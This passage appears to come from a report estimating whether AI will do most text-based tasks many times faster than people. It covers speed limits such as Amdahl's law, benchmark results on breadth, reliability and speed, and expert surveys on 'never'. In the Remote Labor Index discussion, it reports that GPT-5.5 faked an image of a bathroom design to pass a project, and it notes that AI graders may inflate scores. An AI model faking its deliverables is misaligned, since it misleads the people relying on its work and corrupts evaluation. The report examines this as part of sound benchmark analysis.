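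It is hard to say how much more a collective achieves as it grows. A commenter under the reading-group notes claims that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, so that adding scientists hardly increased the total. Others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, and one doubts that science could keep its current pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. The commenter had not published his data, and both explanations fit the decline he describes, so his figures are poor evidence about what a million AI researchers would achieve.

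Multiple copies of an AI can finish a single task sooner than one copy when the task is mostly trial and error and success is easy to recognise. If each ten-minute attempt at a proof has a 2% chance of working, one copy needs 50 attempts on average, or more than eight hours. If 200 copies make independent attempts at once, the chance that at least one succeeds in the first ten minutes is 98%.

The owner of many copies can also exchange some of them for speed by spreading one copy's calculations over more chips. Steinhardt estimates that the hardware for k³ ordinary copies can instead run one copy k² times as fast. If k is 5, then 125 copies that each work at five times human speed become one copy that works at 125 times human speed, and total output falls to a fifth. He thinks this works in theory for speed-ups of 100 times and possibly more. In practice, extra hardware may achieve much less.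 When Zeinali and colleagues ran a model on eight chips instead of one, it finished its tasks only 22% sooner and used more than three times the energy.

### Delays that faster thinking can't remove

In Bostrom's passage, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed watches a dropped teacup fall for several hours. If a colleague took an hour to answer an email, the wait would feel to that mind like more than a year. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects that faster thought would not speed up progress very much, because slower processes like these would soon limit it.

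Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how large this effect is. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and let s be the share of that time which nobody can shorten. The remaining share, 1 − s, goes k times as fast, so it now takes (1 − s)/k. The whole project takes s + (1 − s)/k, and the overall gain in speed is

gain = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

If 10% of the time is fixed (s = 0.1) and the rest goes 100 times as fast (k = 100), the project takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of its original time, so it runs about 9.2 times as fast overall. As k grows, (1 − s)/k shrinks towards zero but s stays the same, so the overall gain can never exceed 1/s, or 10 here.

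| Share of time that is fixed | Gain if the rest is 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Large speedups require almost no waiting. For a 40-hour project to go more than 100 times as fast, the part that AI can't speed up has to take less than 24 minutes. For it to go more than 1,000 times as fast, that part has to take less than 2.4 minutes.

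Many projects involve long delays that don't depend on how fast the researcher works. Cells need time to grow, and a trial may have to follow patients for five years. People can be slow to answer questions, and approvals have to wait for a board to meet or a regulator to work through its applications. Steinhardt expected both data collection and supervision to limit the AI of 2030. He roughly guessed that a model would do several days' worth of human work before it needed a person to steer it, so a model working at five times human speed would be interrupted every several hours.

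Waiting for computers to run experiments also slows AI research. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team, who guessed that ten times the computing power would make the research programme perhaps five times as fast. If the extra power made every computing job ten times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that about 11% of the programme's time now goes on something other than computing.

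But the law applies only if the project keeps the same steps, and a fast thinker could change them. A scientist with the equivalent of a year to think between experiments might need three experiments instead of thirty. If AI also did the work of the colleagues whose replies it was waiting for, those replies would come faster too. Kelly's objection is strong when the plan is fixed, but weaker when there are several ways to reach the goal. It hardly applies to mathematics, which, as Steinhardt points out, people can do purely by thinking and writing.

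### How many times is "many"?

The claim is about performing tasks, so the best measure of speed is the time taken to finish a task. That time should include reasoning, failed attempts and the AI's own checks, but not waiting that would delay a person just as much. Suppose a negotiation takes ten emails, and the other side needs a day to answer each one. A person spends 20 minutes on each email and AI spends 12 seconds. The negotiation lasts about ten days either way, but AI does its share of the work 100 times as fast.

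Calendar time is the right measure for predicting how quickly AI would change science or the economy, but it would make AI look slow for reasons unrelated to AI. Throughput would make AI look too fast. A thousand copies of a model that worked at human speed would count as a thousand times faster than a person, although none of them could finish a memo any sooner. By this measure, AI would reach the threshold almost as soon as it could do the work, because software is easy to copy.

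Measured by latency, whether AI does the two-hour memo "many times faster" than a person depends on the multiple required. Ten times human speed allows 12 minutes, and the model in the example needs less than four. At 100 times, the model has 72 seconds, so it would have to write about 300 tokens per second or generate only a third as many tokens. A person could not read the memo in that time, so people could not review every piece of work at this speed. At 1,000 times, the model has 7.2 seconds. At 100 tokens per second, it could not write out the finished memo in that time even if it did no reasoning first, and generating the full 21,300 tokens would require nearly 3,000 tokens per second.

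AI is least able to work many times faster than people on short tasks. If a person can answer a question in ten seconds, a model that writes 100 tokens per second can write only 100 tokens if it is to answer ten times as fast, ten tokens for 100 times as fast, and one token for 1,000 times as fast.

Ten times is a reasonable minimum for "many times faster", and requiring that speed adds fairly little to the difficulty of doing the work. The writer Gwern argues in *llms can be faster* that no law of nature ties a human-level AI to human speed. A commenter under Erdil's post claims that whenever AI has managed to do a task, it has done it far faster than people. Another comment offers chess as a counterexample. In 1997, a program on an ordinary computer needed far more thinking time than the best humans to play at their level, and IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to match the world champion.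 AI can therefore reach human quality before human speed, but ordinary computers later became much faster, so this is a reason to expect a delay rather than "never".

If the requirement is 1,000 times human speed, however, AI could do every text-based task as well as a professional and still fall short because the hardware isn't fast enough. Any AI that meets this requirement also meets a requirement of ten times, so "never" is at least as probable under the stricter standard and may be much more probable.

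## How close are current systems?

Researchers usually test how many tasks AI can do, how reliably it does them, or how fast, but not all three at once. As of late 2026, speed is seldom the main problem. AI does acceptable work more often than not on short tasks that come with all the necessary information. It does much worse on long projects and on work whose quality is hard to check.

### Breadth

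Mertens and colleagues ran what is probably the broadest test of AI on text-based work. They started from 18,786 tasks in O\*NET and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, pick out the 11,768 on which a language model might save a worker at least 10% of the time. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, wrote short examples of the tasks that included everything needed to do them. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks. Five models from a pool of 41, released between June 2023 and August 2025, attempted each example and were told to write no more than 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them.

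A rating of 7 meant the answer was "minimally sufficient" without edits, 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. So about one in six of the answers counted as successes was worse than an average worker's. The raters judged only whether a manager would accept an answer, and a manager may accept advice that later turns out to be wrong.

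The best models succeeded on about 60% of ninety-minute tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. A preliminary version of the study, with over 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings, estimated about 50% and 65% for the same quarters, on tasks of three to four hours. The difference in task length explains little of the gap between the two versions, because in the full data a tenfold increase in length lowers the success rate by only about 7 percentage points. Most of the gap must come from the additional data and the refitted curves, so these estimates could easily move by a few points again.

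The preliminary version projected that AI would succeed at most text-based tasks 80% to 95% of the time by 2029. The full version projects 88% to 97% by 2030, or 85% to 96% at the quality of an average worker. Mertens and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound because the projections extend the recent rate of improvement, and developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power as fast as they have.

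Surprisingly, task length matters little. A tenth of the ratings were for tasks that take people 25 hours or more, and it's hard to believe that a 700-word answer can often replace three days' work. The examples included information that a worker would have to collect, and left out conversations with colleagues and most work with files and software. The results are therefore good evidence that AI can write answers that experienced workers accept, but weaker evidence that it can do the whole task.

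AI also did worst in the fields where text-based work matters most. Its success rate on written tasks was 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, about 55% in science, engineering, computing and business, and 50% in law.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025) concluded that the best models were approaching the quality of work done by experts with an average of 14 years' experience. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested AI agents, which are models that can operate software and work through many steps without new instructions. It reported that the best agent could do only 2.5% of freelance projects as well as a paid professional.

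The two tests cover very different work. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 whole projects, which took people a median of 11.5 hours. Many involved 3D models, architecture, video or graphic design. They note that earlier tests focused on software, research and writing, where models already did fairly well. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the agents' few successes included report writing and data retrieval. A low score on this index is therefore only weak evidence that AI does badly at text-based tasks.

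The score has also risen fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a human-judged score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, by July 2026. When the Center tried an AI judge, it passed 17.9% of the work of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file, which contained a crude model. Scores that depend on AI graders may be too high for the same reason.

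Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has newer results on 122 professional tasks across 55 sub-industries. The tasks include extracting figures from a company's annual filing, calculating legal fees from a billing register, and some 3D and video work. In November 2026 the best agent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, completed 45.9% of them. Its average score with partial credit was 77.4%, so it often did much of a task but got something wrong. On other tests that Snorkel AI lists, the best agents completed 46% of legal workflows, 31% of insurance underwriting decisions and 16% of financial models in spreadsheets.

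These percentages don't tell us what share of office work AI can do. People who design such tests tend to choose tasks that current models often fail, because a test that every model passed couldn't be used to compare them. But *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review of GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar test, found the tasks so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could do whole jobs.

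### Reliability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures reliability by a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which a model should succeed at a given rate, such as 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours might take ten minutes or ten days to do a task that takes an expert eight hours, so the horizon does not measure the model's speed.

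Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR finds the horizon. METR runs each model about eight times on every task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve of the same form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₁₀(T)

Here p is the chance of success, T is the time a person needs, a depends on how good the model is, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues found b to be 0.27, compared with 1.08 in the data from METR's original study.

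The value of b determines how much shorter tasks must be when users require more reliability. Raising p from 70% to 80% adds 0.54 to the left side, so T has to shrink by a factor of 10^(0.54/b). Tasks have to be about a third as long with METR's value, and a hundredth as long with the value from Mertens and colleagues. This is why the best models in the Mertens study could do 70% of tasks that take an hour and a half, but reached 80% only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

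METR's time horizons have grown quickly. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. It had too few tasks of that length, so the far end of the curve depended on a few results and the curve's assumed shape.

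*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish has been doubling every 3.6 months. However, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the human times for the added tasks as estimates. If nobody timed people on the longest tasks, the one-week figure is less certain than the earlier figures in minutes.

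A computer can mark most of the tasks used to measure these horizons, and AI does best on work of that kind. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that its model scored 98% on a set of research-level mathematics problems. The model also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Programming results vary by test. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts at tasks in Rails, a toolkit for building websites. The best model solved 65% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder set of software tasks listed by Snorkel AI.

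AI is much less reliable on tasks where success is hard to define. In one of METR's new tests, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote those papers judged that the agents had made no substantial progress on the questions, and rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of work on a question they have already answered themselves. But METR's tests support the same conclusion, and research takes more than good engineering.

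Repeated trials are another way to test reliability. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, had models attempt each of a set of office tasks five times. Claude Fable 5 succeeded all five times on 57.8% of the tasks, more than any other model. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, this result would imply a success rate of about 90% per attempt. More likely, the model succeeded at some tasks almost every time and at others hardly ever. Either way, it could do more than half of these tasks quite dependably, though Toloka designed the test and chose the tasks itself.

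Evidence from ordinary work is less favourable than METR's chart. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention. An intervention might be anything from granting access to a file to correcting the whole approach, but the threshold requires AI to do the work unaided. Counting those tasks as failures would cut the success rate by more than half.

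In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI's horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's estimates. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. He attributes the gap to tests favouring clear-cut tasks, which are easy to mark, and this explanation fits the results on research and judgement. But his figures may understate progress, because people probably give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down its success rate.

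### Speed

Mertens and colleagues did not time the models, but the 700-word limit on answers gives a rough estimate of their speed. People needed a median of 2.75 hours. A 700-word answer is about 930 tokens, which takes nine seconds at 100 tokens per second, or over 1,000 times human speed. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, as in the earlier memo example, it takes about three and a half minutes, which is 47 times human speed. On tasks of this kind, AI could be several times slower than that and still meet a requirement of ten times human speed.

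If AI had to work 1,000 times faster than people, it would have little time to reason, and models can do much less without reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without writing out any working. GPT-5.5 was right half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. The length of task that models can do this way has doubled about once a year since 2019, far more slowly than METR's time horizon. Answering a three-minute question in 100 tokens would take one second, or 180 times human speed.

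Direct timings of AI and people on the same work are rare, but two time savings that Zeinali and colleagues measured on GDPval tasks can be combined. If both applied to the same task, a job that takes an unaided expert 100 minutes would take an expert with AI 77 minutes (23% less) and the model alone about 12 minutes (84% less than the expert with AI). The model would then be about eight times as fast as the unaided expert, slightly short of ten times.

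Agents that operate software are slower than models that only write. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra needs roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of work done through a computer's screen, compared with 75 minutes for its predecessor. OpenAI doesn't report how long people take on these tasks. Astra would be ten times as fast as a person if the tasks took people nearly seven hours each.

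Snorkel AI's table lists each agent's total runtime and output tokens. If both cover the same attempts, the four best agents wrote only about 18 to 38 tokens per second. Models can usually write faster than this, so the agents presumably spent much of their time waiting for programs to run, which may explain part of the delay. A higher token rate would then help less than it seems to. For example, OpenAI sells a fast mode for Astra that gives up to twice the normal speed at twice the price. If an agent spends half its time writing, this mode shortens the whole task by at most a quarter.

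AI is often faster than people at programming. In Kryukov and Petrov's test, the median attempt by Claude Fable 5.1 took 5.4 minutes. They don't report how long a developer would need, but an attempt of that length is at least ten times as fast as a person on any task that would take the person 54 minutes or more. The Center for AI Safety notes that current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art work that would take a person hours. Its index doesn't test for speed, though. Agents have up to 24 hours per project, so one could pass after taking twice as long as the median freelancer.

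The most striking claim about speed comes from a single project, in which Jarred Sumner used AI to rewrite Bun, his tool for running JavaScript programs, in a different programming language. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works for Anthropic, and that he used an early version of Claude Fable 5. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, 64 copies of Claude worked at once at one stage, and the agents translated all 535,496 lines in about two days, with two AI reviews of every change. The new code would not compile into a working program, and the agents spent about 12 more hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

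*The Rustification of Bun*, a forum post, reports that the whole job took 11 days and cost about $165,000. It quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would have needed a full year, which makes the agents 33 times as fast in calendar time. But the agents could work day and night, for at most 264 hours over the 11 days. If each engineer works 2,000 hours a year, the agents were about eight times as fast as the team in working hours. Their advantage over a single engineer would be larger, because one person would have needed longer than the team.

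The case shows that AI can do a very large text-based task quickly, but this task suited AI unusually well. The old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, the work could be split among many copies of the AI, and software could catch many of the mistakes. The AI also had help from Sumner, who planned the work and rearranged it when it was going too slowly. And nobody did the rewrite by hand, so the time people would have needed is a guess by someone whose employer sells the AI.

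Workers' own estimates are even less reliable. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's report on Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Staff also told METR that AI still contributed to research more by assisting people than by working fully autonomously.

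### How much of the threshold AI has reached

AI is probably at least ten times as fast as people on most short text-based tasks that come with the necessary information, and it produces acceptable work on more than half of them. Whether that is often enough depends on how often people succeed. Mertens and colleagues did not have the raters score any human answers, so a success rate of 70% might be far below a competent worker's or fairly close to it. The newest models they tested date from August 2025, and today's would very likely do better. In mathematics and programming, AI already does some expert-level work at many times human speed when the results are easy to check.

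Even so, AI has not reached the threshold. Many of the hours people spend on intellectual work go to projects with many steps, and the best agents fail more than half of the tasks in most of the professional tests. The tests also leave out much of the text-based work that depends on other people, such as negotiating by email or learning how a firm operates by asking colleagues. AI may be good at this work, but there is little evidence either way.

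The remaining gap is mostly in quality and reliability. A week-long project takes a person about 40 hours, so an AI that could do it properly in four would be ten times as fast. Current agents usually take less than four hours on the tasks they attempt.

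## What have experts and forecasters said about "ever" and "never"?

Researchers have surveyed experts about human-level machines since at least 1972. Most of these surveys asked for a date, and only a few let people answer "never". In those few, between 4% and 41% of respondents did, but the questions differed too much for the figures to show a trend.

The share of a group that answers "never" can also differ from the average probability the group gives it. Someone who thinks "never" is 60% likely and someone who is certain of it would both pick "never" from a list, while someone who thinks it is 40% likely would pick a date. If a tenth of a group answers "never", the group's average probability could be well above or well below 10%.

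### Polls that allowed "never"

In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists answered a poll about when computers would show "intelligence at adult human level". The AI researcher Donald Michie published the results a year later. Müller and Bostrom report that 1% answered 10 years, 17% answered 20, 19% answered 50 and 25% answered more than 50. These figures add up to only 62%, perhaps because more than a third of the respondents gave no answer, or perhaps because the figures are numbers of people, not percentages, which would account for 62 of the 67. There is no figure for "never", so anyone who expected that probably answered "more than 50 years" or skipped the question.

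In 2006, Dartmouth College in the US held AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth meeting at which AI research began. The organisers asked participants to vote on when machines would first be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never", about 41% each.

AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* relays two good reasons not to rely on this result, both from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser: many of the voters were probably college students, and some may have thought the question was partly about whether machines could be conscious.

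Another vote on the same day supports his second point. Only 15 of 110 voters thought people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. The vote about every aspect of intelligence had 13 more voters, so if all 110 took part in both, they included at least 37 of the 50 who chose "never" in that vote. In that case, at least 22 people thought that we would one day know enough to simulate human thought, but that no machine would ever simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The threshold requires much less than every aspect, so some of the people who voted "never" in 2006 may well have expected AI to reach it.

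Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, is more useful because respondents gave probabilities. They received 170 answers from the 549 people they wrote to, who were participants in conferences on the theory of AI and on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and 100 of the most-cited authors in the field. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This definition includes manual jobs and leaves out speed, but the words "most" and "typical" make it much closer to this report's threshold than the definitions in later surveys that covered every task.

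Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They then named the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist. For each probability, they could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". Two people ticked "never" for 10%, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%.

Ticking "never" for 90% means that the respondent's probability never climbs as high as 90%, however long people keep trying. Such a person gives "never" more than a 10% chance. Ticking it for 50% means giving "never" more than 50%, and ticking it for 10% means giving it more than 90%. Suppose everyone who didn't tick a box named a year. Then 142 people gave "never" at most 10%, 21 gave it between 10% and 50%, five gave it between 50% and 90%, and two gave it more than 90%. The average of all 170 must be somewhere between these limits:

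lowest average = (142 × 0 + 21 × 10 + 5 × 50 + 2 × 90) / 170 ≈ 4%

highest average = (142 × 10 + 21 × 50 + 5 × 90 + 2 × 100) / 170 ≈ 18%

No other survey of experts comes as close to measuring a probability of "never". But the answers are more than thirteen years old, and they leave out futures in which a disaster stops science. Some respondents also seem not to have worked out what their answers implied. On a question about promising research methods, 17.8%, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only seven of the 170 gave "never" more than a 50% chance.

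The often-quoted median of 2075 for a 90% chance leaves out the 28 people who ticked "never" for that probability. If Müller and Bostrom had counted those answers as later than any year, the median would have been later.

Doubts about one kind of technology can also look like a belief in "never". A respondent in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a collection of remarks from the same survey, didn't believe that a machine "based on digital technology" could combine many different human abilities, but thought that biological computers might begin a new era. AI that ran on a biological computer would count towards the threshold.

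Experts are more sceptical that machines will far surpass people. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* lists a 2016 poll with 80 responses, in which 25% said superintelligence would never occur and 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years. Someone could hold either view and still expect AI to do ordinary professional work quickly.

The most recent poll with an answer like "never" is Cybernews's poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. In it, 22.3% said AGI already exists, and Playtech reports that four people (3.9%) said it cannot be achieved. Even if the 103 were a random sample of researchers, the true share who believe AGI cannot be achieved could be from about 1% to 10%.

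In the same poll, 52.4% said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the poll, puts the figure at 69.6% for superintelligence. Since only 3.9% called AGI impossible, nearly half of the researchers must have thought it needed a breakthrough but could still happen. Many researchers therefore doubt today's methods, but few of them seem to conclude that no method will ever work.

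### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *FAQ* says it writes to every author it can contact from leading AI conferences and journals, and pays people to take part. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15% of those contacted that year responded. For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 responses, or 10%. The group analysed 1,580 of those responses after removing the ones from people it had invited by mistake.

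These surveys are much larger than Müller and Bostrom's but less informative about "never". Half of the respondents in 2023 had to say how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. A researcher who gave "never" a 20% chance could not truthfully name any number of years for 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their answers covered nothing after about 2073. Grace and colleagues then fitted curves that always climb towards 100%, so the combined forecast can't show how many researchers doubted that HLMI would ever come.

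In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed experts' answers, combining those about all tasks with those about all occupations. By his calculation, the median expert gave a 20% chance that machines would be able to do all of them by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. That leaves at most a 20% chance of "never", but this figure depends heavily on the fitted curves because 2103 is well beyond the years that most respondents considered.

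The combined figure of 80% also mixes two kinds of probability, because only the respondents who forecast HLMI had to assume that science would continue without disruption. As a result, it is unclear exactly what the 80% is the probability of.

The experts disagreed widely about the nearer date. Their median probability of automation by 2048 was 20%, but a quarter of them put it below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

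### Forecasts that stop at 2100

A forecast for 2100 can be turned into an upper limit on "never". AI either reaches the threshold by 2100, reaches it later or never reaches it, so

P(never) = 1 − P(by 2100) − P(after 2100).

A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that AI will reach this level by 2100 has 20% left to split between "after 2100" and "never". If 12 percentage points go to "after 2100", "never" gets 8%. "Never" gets the full 20% only if the forecaster thinks there is no chance of it happening after 2100, which would be a strange belief for someone who thinks it could easily happen in the 2090s.

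The best recent forecast of this kind comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how the panel works and lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among its experts. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists.

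The AGI in this question has to outperform nine in ten professionals, be on sale, and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. AI could reach this report's threshold without meeting any of these conditions. If AI that good would also be many times faster than people, which seems likely, the chance of "never" should be lower than the chance that this sort of AGI never arrives.

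The panel also gave dates for AGI on the assumption that it comes before 2100. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by the panel's median 80% chance of AGI by 2100 gives an unconditional forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This is rough, because the person with the median probability may not be the person with the median date. The forecast still rises between 2065 and 2100, though more slowly. Unless it stops rising in 2100, part of the remaining 20% is the chance that AGI comes after 2100.

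But a forecast of what panelists will say can differ from a forecast of the event itself. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that AGI will exist by 2100 but thinks there is only an 85% chance that most panelists would then acknowledge it. She should answer about 81%. Someone who read that as her forecast of AGI itself would conclude that she might put the probability of "never" as high as 19%, when she actually puts it at 5% at most.

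Most panelists might also make the opposite mistake and agree that AGI exists when it doesn't, as some of the researchers in the Cybernews poll may already have done. If a forecaster's 80% includes a 10% chance of this, he gives real AGI only a 70% chance by 2100, and the chance of "never" could be as high as 30%. So the panel's 20% is a good estimate of the upper limit on "never", but not a strict limit.

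The institute has itself mistaken a predicted share of panelists for a probability. For a different question, it asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. It later corrected the wording, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. A forecaster could be certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" and still think there is no chance that most of them will. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

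A median also hides extreme opinions. Suppose five experts put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 95%, 90%, 80%, 30% and 5%. The median is 80%, but the average is only 60%, so their average probability of "never" could be as high as 40%. If the two most doubtful experts had said 75% and 70% instead, the median would still be 80%, but the average would be 82%. Anyone who wants to give every expert equal weight needs the average, or better still, the full list of answers.

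In 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting project, estimated the chance that in some year by 2100 the world economy would be more than 15% larger than in any earlier year. This question has little to do with "never". Growth that fast would be a sign that AI had transformed the economy, but slower growth would not show that AI had failed to reach the threshold, because firms might adopt it slowly or lack the factories and energy to grow faster. Someone could give growth above 15% a 3% chance and still be almost certain that AI will be able to do most intellectual work.

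### How late individual forecasters' dates go

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The remaining 25% covers both later years and "never". He attributes it mainly to a "residual uncertainty" that he may be fundamentally wrong about everything. He also wants to allow for the views of some smart people who expect much slower AI progress, and admits to overusing the rule of thumb that nothing ever happens. These are reasons to doubt his forecast, but none describes a permanent obstacle, so most of the 25% probably belongs to late dates rather than "never".

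The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that forecasters should spread their probability over a wide range of years. He points out that well-informed people still disagree, so anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong. His own median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years from now. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His interval leaves about 10% for all later dates and "never" together.

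Transformative AI in this sense is harder to achieve than the threshold. AI could do most text-based tasks many times faster than people without doubling the rate of progress, if experiments or regulation took up most of the time. So Ord's figures imply a probability of less than 10% for "never", provided he expects transformative AI to be fast.

Ord applies his argument only to dates, but it works for "never" too. If 4% of well-informed people were certain of "never" and the rest gave it a 2% chance, someone who trusted them all equally would give it about 6%. That is three times the median, and two-thirds of it would come from the 4% who were certain. How much weight they deserve depends on whether they have a good argument, which a poll can't show.

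Even forecasters who expect advanced AI soon allow for very late dates. Ord reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, considers 2028 the most likely year for AI that can match the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, but he gives a 10% chance to dates more than 25 years away. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, published forecasts in January 2026 in which one author's probability reached 90% only in 2165 and another's only in 2195.

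Those forecasts may already be out of date. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites an update that the project published in November 2026. According to the update's title, an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, will happen in 2027 "After All". The forecasters' median dates have probably moved earlier. Their 90% dates may have moved much less, because those depend on the chance that the forecasters have misunderstood AI progress altogether, and a few months of good results can't rule that out.

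We can learn very little about "never" from a median date. Ord gives Ege Erdil, whose work on the speed of AI came up earlier, as an example of someone with long timelines, because his median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Taken alone, that median is compatible with any probability of "never" up to 50%. So is the median on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Erdil and the users of Metaculus may think "never" is less likely than that, but we can't tell from their medians alone.

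### How far the forecasts can be trusted

The choice of respondents affects the answers. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65% of the people from the conferences about building AGI replied, but only 10% of the Greek association's members did. As a result, the conference attendees gave 42% of all the answers. Their median year for a 90% chance was 2065, compared with 2093 for the Greek researchers.

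*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. Someone who thought machines could never think might choose a different career. But the AI Impacts surveys probably also have the opposite problem. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample had too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the places where it found people to invite.

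Researchers at these companies seem to expect faster progress than academics do. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The academics were more sceptical that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. The researchers agreed that AI systems could eventually improve themselves, and disagreed mostly about when. The sample is too small to measure how much the two groups differ, but the interviews suggest that a survey with more company researchers would produce earlier dates.

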